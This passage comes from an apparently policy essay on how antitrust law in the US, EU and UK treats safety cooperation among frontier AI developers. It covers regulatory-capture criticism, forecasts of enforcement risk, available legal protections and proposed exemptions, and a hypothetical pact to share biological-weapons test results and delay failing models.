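Critics on the right and the left accuse the leading developers of using safety to keep out competitors. Ferguson said the developers were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calls Amodei's strategy regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and compliance with complicated rules, and that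 limits on open models would push smaller developers out of the market.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar argument from the left. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and has not delayed its plans to go public. He also objects that Anthropic wants the government to require tests and audits it already carries out. On this view, a company can sincerely fear AI and still propose only the rules that suit it.

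In August, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a post prompted by the investor Gavin Baker's criticism of him on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to the most advanced models.

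The revenue threshold in California's SB 53 is a good answer to Miller's example of a ten-person start-up that cannot cope with the paperwork. The law, which Anthropic supported, applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, 130 times the threshold.

An exemption based on size protects a challenger only while it stays small, and a company that wants to overtake the leaders will probably have to spend as much on training as they do. The exemption wouldn't help a developer of open models near the frontier either. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite heavy regulation, but opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

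More evidence could strengthen or weaken the charge:

- **Who writes the standards.** The critics would have a much better case if the largest developers wrote them privately and left out smaller companies and makers of open models.
- **What happens when the leader changes.** If everyone stops on the same day, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Anthropic would be more convincing if it still wanted the same limits after losing its lead.
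- **Whether challengers catch up.** If new companies reached the frontier during a slowdown, it would be hard to argue that the slowdown was protecting anyone.
- **What the companies give up.** Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, which cost it some privacy and control. Karpf doubts that this is much of a sacrifice, because evaluators who hope for a job at Anthropic may go easy on it.

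On present evidence, the charge that safety is a pretext for limiting competition is stronger against standards that the leading developers agree among themselves than against laws that exempt small companies. The charge matters more in politics than in court, where a sincere motive would not protect an agreement to pause development. Officials suspicious of big business and officials suspicious of regulation can both use it, and climate alliances never faced an objection with such broad appeal.

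### A forecast for each type of cooperation

The forecast below assumes that Congress does not pass an antitrust exemption or a law requiring a pause by the end of 2028. Each percentage is a rough estimate of the chance that a federal agency or a state will bring an antitrust case by then, if several leading developers openly adopt that type of cooperation.

| Type of cooperation | Likely reaction | Chance of a government case | Would developers persist? |
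|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing information about attacks and failures** | Tolerance, and encouragement where the threat is Chinese | Under 5% | Yes; members get something useful that they would lose by leaving |
| **Joint testing** | Tolerance, with questions about access to unreleased models | About 5% | Probably |
| **Common minimum safeguards** | Suspicion, especially if small or open-model developers complain | About 15% | Yes, if a public body sets the minimum; otherwise some would leave |
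| **Joint conditions for releasing models** | An investigation and private lawsuits | About 40% | Some would switch to similar policies of their own |
| **Coordinated pause** | Open opposition from the administration, and private lawsuits almost at once | About 65% | Few would join, and one departure could end it |

The figures would change if the politics changed. A serious accident that the public blamed on AI would make officials more willing to accept release conditions and perhaps a short pause. A Chinese model that overtook the American ones would make any slowdown harder to defend, but would probably increase support for sharing information.

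Two cases can't support precise numbers, and these two are not independent, because they involve the same president, the same section of the Sherman Act and some of the same officials. Neither has produced a final judgment, and the AI lawsuit is less than three months old. The cases also differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which difference will matter most.

The climate episode helps predict how companies will behave before any court has ruled, but it adds little about officials' views of a pause, which they have already made clear. Several smaller cases, including the insurers who left within weeks and the carmakers who kept their deal, suggest that companies stay in an agreement when it serves their own business. The first sign that AI was following the same path would be a state attorney general demanding developers' records of their safety talks. The campaign against the banks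 began with a similar demand, two years before most of them left.

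## Which legal protections for climate cooperation could cover AI safety?

Existing protections cover AI developers fairly well when they test models together, share their findings or write open safety standards, but none reliably covers an agreement to delay a model or stop work. In the United States, a federal agency's approval doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing, so the most useful protections are those that bind every plaintiff.

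### Europe's conditions for shared standards

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines include a safe harbour for sustainability standards, such as a common label for low-carbon packaging. A safe harbour is a set of conditions under which an authority accepts an agreement without a detailed investigation. This one has six:

- The process is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
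- Companies that stay outside don't have to comply.
- Members are free to go further than the standard.
- Members exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
- Everyone has access to the result on fair terms.
- Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or lower quality, or its members hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

A standard that misses a condition isn't automatically illegal, but its members have to defend it under the ordinary rules.

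A common test for dangerous capabilities could meet all six conditions for the safe harbour. The leading AI developers hold far more than 20% of their market, so they would have to show that the test has little effect on price or quality, which should be easy. This is harder to show for a shared safeguard, because filters like Anthropic's make a model more expensive to run. A joint delay would almost certainly fall outside the safe harbour, since it keeps a better product from customers.

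Developers may not need to prove that AI safety counts as sustainability. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) describes similar safeguards in the EU's framework for ordinary technical standards, including open and voluntary participation and limits on exchanging sensitive information. The guidelines constrain the Commission, but a national court could still disagree with the Commission.

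### Asking the regulator first

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has an open-door policy for environmental agreements. Companies or charities describe a plan, and the CMA gives an informal view on it. If the CMA raises no concerns and the applicants have told it everything relevant, it will not fine them later, even if it changes its mind about the agreement. WWF-UK used this policy to get the CMA's view on the supermarkets' plan for suppliers' net-zero targets. An organisation such as the Frontier Model Forum could do the same for AI developers, so that they would not have to negotiate the details among themselves first. But the CMA would have to extend the policy to AI, and its advice does not prevent private claims.

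The closest American equivalent is the Justice Department's business review letter. Felstead lists three possible answers: the department does not presently intend to sue, it will sue, or it declines to state its intentions. A favourable letter gives only the department's present view. It is also available only for conduct that has not started, so it could not clear anything the four companies in the *Buist* lawsuit may already have agreed.

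The procedure suits technical cooperation. Requests most often concern joint ventures or sharing business information, according to ProMarket. Singh proposed a letter for Project Glasswing in the same publication. In 2020 the department reviewed Avanci's 5G platform, through which patent owners license their technology together, and found it unlikely to harm competition. ICLE notes that the department relied partly on the owners' freedom to license separately. AI developers could offer a similar assurance by letting each member of a testing scheme decide alone what to do with the results.

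Felstead suggests that developers may not have asked because, if the department refused to answer, they would be more uncertain and would fear an investigation. The department also normally publishes the request and its reply, so a plaintiff could read what the companies wanted to do. The *Buist* subscribers already use the public request for a waiver as evidence. Still, asking the department about joint testing seems worth the risk, since a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them.

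The FTC can issue advisory opinions on proposed conduct that raises a new or important question. If the commissioners approve a plan and later withdraw their approval, the agency will not pursue a company for what it did in good faith while relying on that approval. An opinion from the FTC's staff gives less protection. Neither kind of opinion binds the Justice Department, the states or private plaintiffs.

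### Protections that also work against private plaintiffs

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers more protection than a letter does because it applies to suits by any antitrust plaintiff, including suits under similar state laws. It guarantees that courts will judge joint research contracts under the rule of reason, and it lets members who notify the Justice Department and the FTC limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. If a plaintiff lost $50 million, for example, a notified venture would owe $50 million instead of $150 million.

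Companies have used the law for environmental research. Groups run by the Southwest Research Institute in Texas, for example, have filed notices for joint work on cleaner diesel engines. Felstead thinks AI developers who design attacks on each other's models or exchange ways of measuring the models' reliability would probably qualify too. The protection for research ventures requires a contract, so informal conversations between safety teams may not qualify. A standards body can get similar protection, but that protection does not cover the companies that take part in it.

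The law's main limit is that it does not cover agreements on marketing or supply. It also does not cover exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices unless the project reasonably requires them. It could therefore protect a joint venture to study a dangerous capability without protecting its members' promise not to sell models with that capability.

Competitors also have strong protection when they petition the government together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads could jointly campaign for laws that would hurt truckers, even if hurting them was the purpose. In 2007, General Electric, DuPont and several energy companies joined environmental groups in calling for a federal cap on emissions. Similarly, AI developers can jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause.

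This protection covers asking for a rule, but it does not let companies impose the rule on the market themselves. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to keep plastic pipes out of its code. The Court refused them immunity, even though many states and cities routinely turned that code into law and the steel makers claimed that plastic was a fire hazard. It would probably treat AI developers the same way if they used a private safety standard to shut out open models, even if they hoped the government would later adopt it.

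The Defense Production Act could protect much more, but only if the president chooses to use it. Section 708 lets the president consult companies and approve "voluntary agreements and plans of action" that help provide for the national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition could not reasonably achieve the same purpose, and federal officials oversee the companies' meetings. In 2020 the government used this section to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

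There is no obvious climate precedent for using section 708, but it fits some AI dangers well. Felstead mentions section 708 only as a subject for future research. An approved agreement would give Amodei the government mediation he asked for. It could let companies share information about AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and perhaps even briefly delay a model that made such attacks easy. However, the Trump administration has already criticised the companies' request for an exemption, so it is unlikely to invite them to agree on a general slowdown.

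| US protection | What a company gets | Who has to respect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Business review letter** | A statement that the Justice Department does not presently intend to sue | The Justice Department, and only while its view stays the same |
| **FTC advisory opinion** | The FTC's view of a proposed plan | The FTC, which can withdraw it |
| **Collaboration guidelines** | A description of how the agencies judge agreements | The two agencies, with room for exceptions |
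| **Cooperative research law** | The rule of reason and, after notice, single damages | Federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs |
| **Joint petitioning** | Immunity for genuine lobbying | Federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs |
| **Defense Production Act agreement** | A defence for conduct within the approved plan | Federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs |

Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can legally do more safety work together than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. He is right about research and testing, but most of the legal options for a coordinated slowdown depend on the government taking part.

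### The inquiry into new guidelines

The FTC and the Justice Department opened their inquiry into new collaboration guidelines on 23 February 2026 and originally set a deadline of 24 April for comments. Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, and he now said that the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance. He is therefore more likely to support guidance on AI safety than his suspicion of an exemption might suggest.

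Several submissions to the inquiry asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation among AI developers. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, made the clearest request in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He wants the agencies to state that they ordinarily won't challenge shared testing methods, common categories for reporting incidents or joint work to stop models from producing dangerous content. His safe harbours exclude plain agreements on output, and he warns against using safety as a pretext for a cartel. His proposal would probably protect most of the Frontier Model Forum's work but not an agreement to pause AI development.

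ICLE used AI safety to illustrate the problems caused by the lack of guidelines. It cited the joint tests that OpenAI and Anthropic limited to public models, and a Bloomberg report that developers sharing information about attempts to copy their models were unsure how much the law allowed. ICLE asked for a safe harbour for sharing technical information about cyberattacks, regardless of the participants' market share. It also asked for one for pooled data, provided that an independent third party manages the data, the data include no current prices or business plans, and others have fair access.

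ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* shows why simply restoring the old rules would help AI developers less. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, did not discuss AI safety cooperation, but it asked the agencies to bring back three earlier safe harbours:

- **Market share.** The members together hold no more than 20% of each affected market. If five frontier developers had equal shares, any two would hold 40%.
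- **Independent research.** At least three comparable research efforts remain outside the project. With five developers, two could work together and leave three outside, but a third member would break the limit.
- **Old, combined data.** A third party collects information that is more than three months old, at least five companies contribute to each statistic, and nobody can identify one company's data. A warning about a dangerous model has to be recent and usually has to identify the model, so it would fail almost every part of this test.

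AI developers would therefore gain more from guidance written for safety work than from a return to the 2000 guidelines. A good starting point is a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They distinguished attack methods from prices and business plans, and the same distinction works for jailbreaks. It works less well for the capabilities of an unreleased model, which are also commercially sensitive.

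The agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December 2026. They could withdraw even excellent guidelines after the next election. They withdrew the old ones after 24 years, without a replacement or a transition period.

### Should Congress write an exemption?

Felstead prefers legislation because it is more durable, and he proposes two changes that would protect very different conduct. One would amend the cooperative research law to allow some restrictions on output, which could include a coordinated pause. Developers would have to link the restriction to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and agree on it through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review.

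His other proposal would protect information sharing. It follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyberattacks. The Law Reform Institute drafted a similar exemption in May 2025 for information or assistance used to prevent, investigate or reduce a "frontier model risk". The draft would still let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports it, although the word "assistance" is vague enough to cause arguments. The Banks–Schiff bill would also protect some delays.

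Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One wanted prompt business review letters and FTC opinions. Another thought a standards organisation could handle safety under existing law. A third favoured regulating AI directly, because the leading developers had shown that their incentives would not make their models safe. At least one was open to an exemption and warned that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a "slippery slope".

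The experts make a good case against a broad exemption, but guidance does not protect developers from the private lawsuits they already face. Four private subscribers brought *Buist*, and no federal agency can make them drop it. An expert who preferred guidance pointed out that agencies can easily amend or withdraw it if it turns out badly, which gives a company considering a three-year agreement a good reason not to rely on it.

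Hanley and Rao would structure safety talks without giving the companies an exemption. This seems right for talks about testing, where developers could keep product managers out of them and have an independent administrator remove launch dates from what they share. Abbott and ICLE recommend similar safeguards. But good procedure can't make an agreement lawful if its whole purpose is to delay products. A careful agenda and full minutes might even make that agreement easier to prove.

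The strongest case is therefore for a narrow exemption for sharing safety information. Developers would know that no plaintiff could successfully sue them for the sharing it covers, and customers would lose little, since each company could still build and sell what it liked. An exemption for pauses would require much more trust in the companies, because they would decide together how long customers had to wait for new products.

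Exemptions can also expire. Congress gave the 2015 cybersecurity law an end date, and the law lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress temporarily revived it. A pause that relied on a temporary exemption could become illegal partway through.

### A law that orders the pause

Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop when a model reached a specified danger level. The closest climate precedent is the Dutch government's decision to close the coal plants despite the competition regulator's opinion.

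An antitrust exemption would let developers agree to pause, but a developer could refuse to join and take customers from those that stopped. A mandate would bind unwilling developers too, at least those within the government's reach. It would also make elected politicians responsible for the harm to customers and for deciding whose safety counts, a decision antitrust courts are badly placed to make. But legislators could choose a poor test and be slow to correct it, whereas companies could adjust their own agreement in days.

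A law mandating a pause would leave developers little to agree on if it specified the test, the failing score and the conditions for resuming work. A law that only required them to "coordinate an appropriate pause" would leave them to settle its length and scope among themselves, and a plaintiff could challenge those choices. Neither law would protect a side agreement to freeze prices or divide up customers during the pause.

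*AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of the speed limit on AI self-improvement that Amodei wants written into law. Anthropic needs no antitrust protection for a limit it applies to itself. Parekh adds that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which may help the pending AI bills, although President Trump could veto them.

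### Four developers, two promises

Suppose four frontier developers sign a contract to run the same test on every new model, checking whether it would help someone make biological weapons. They promise to send one another the results within a week and not to release a model that fails until it passes. Both promises are close to what developers have discussed.

| Protection | Sharing the test results | Delaying release after a failure |
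|---|---|---|
| **EU standards safe harbour** | Likely, if others can join and the results contain no unnecessary business information | Unlikely, because the delay withholds a product |
| **Business review letter** | A good candidate | Probably a refusal to answer, or a warning |
| **Cooperative research law** | Probably covered | Excluded as a limit on supplying a product |
| **Joint petitioning** | Does not cover the exchange itself | Covers asking for a law, not delaying in the meantime |
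| **Defense Production Act** | Possible, if the president approves | Possible in law, unlikely in current politics |
| **Law Reform Institute draft** | Covered | Not clearly covered |
| **Felstead's amendment for pauses** | Not needed | Covered, if the delay is narrow, temporary and reviewable |
| **A mandate** | Covered, if the law requires the exchange | Covered, if the law requires the delay |

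The developers can start sharing under existing law. They should put the exchange in a written contract and notify both federal agencies, which would limit damages if someone sued. They could also ask the Justice Department for a letter. An independent tester could report only the result and the dangerous behaviour, leaving out the model's launch date, price and other abilities. Some legal risk would remain because the four would still learn that a rival's new model was nearly ready. A court would weigh that against the value of the warning.

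The promise to delay is much riskier, even though it looks sensible and affects only the model that failed. Each developer would be obliged to its competitors to keep a product off the market. The developers could argue that this is a minimum safety standard and that a court should apply the rule of reason, but the cooperative research law would not guarantee that treatment. Their argument would be even weaker if one failure obliged all four to stop, as in some pause designs.

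Putting the promises to exchange test results and to delay in one contract could also make the exchange harder to defend, because a plaintiff could describe the results as members' signals for when to hold back. Separate contracts would help only if the exchange was useful by itself and did not depend on the delay.

A safer arrangement is to share the results under contract and leave the release decision to each company. Each of the four could publish its own policy of not releasing a model that fails, and California's SB 53 could give that policy some legal force. The companies would have to write their policies independently, since four identical policies after a private meeting would look like an agreement. A company could still weaken its policy when a competitor got ahead. A contract forbidding that would bring back the antitrust problem, but the four could lawfully ask Congress together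 to forbid it.
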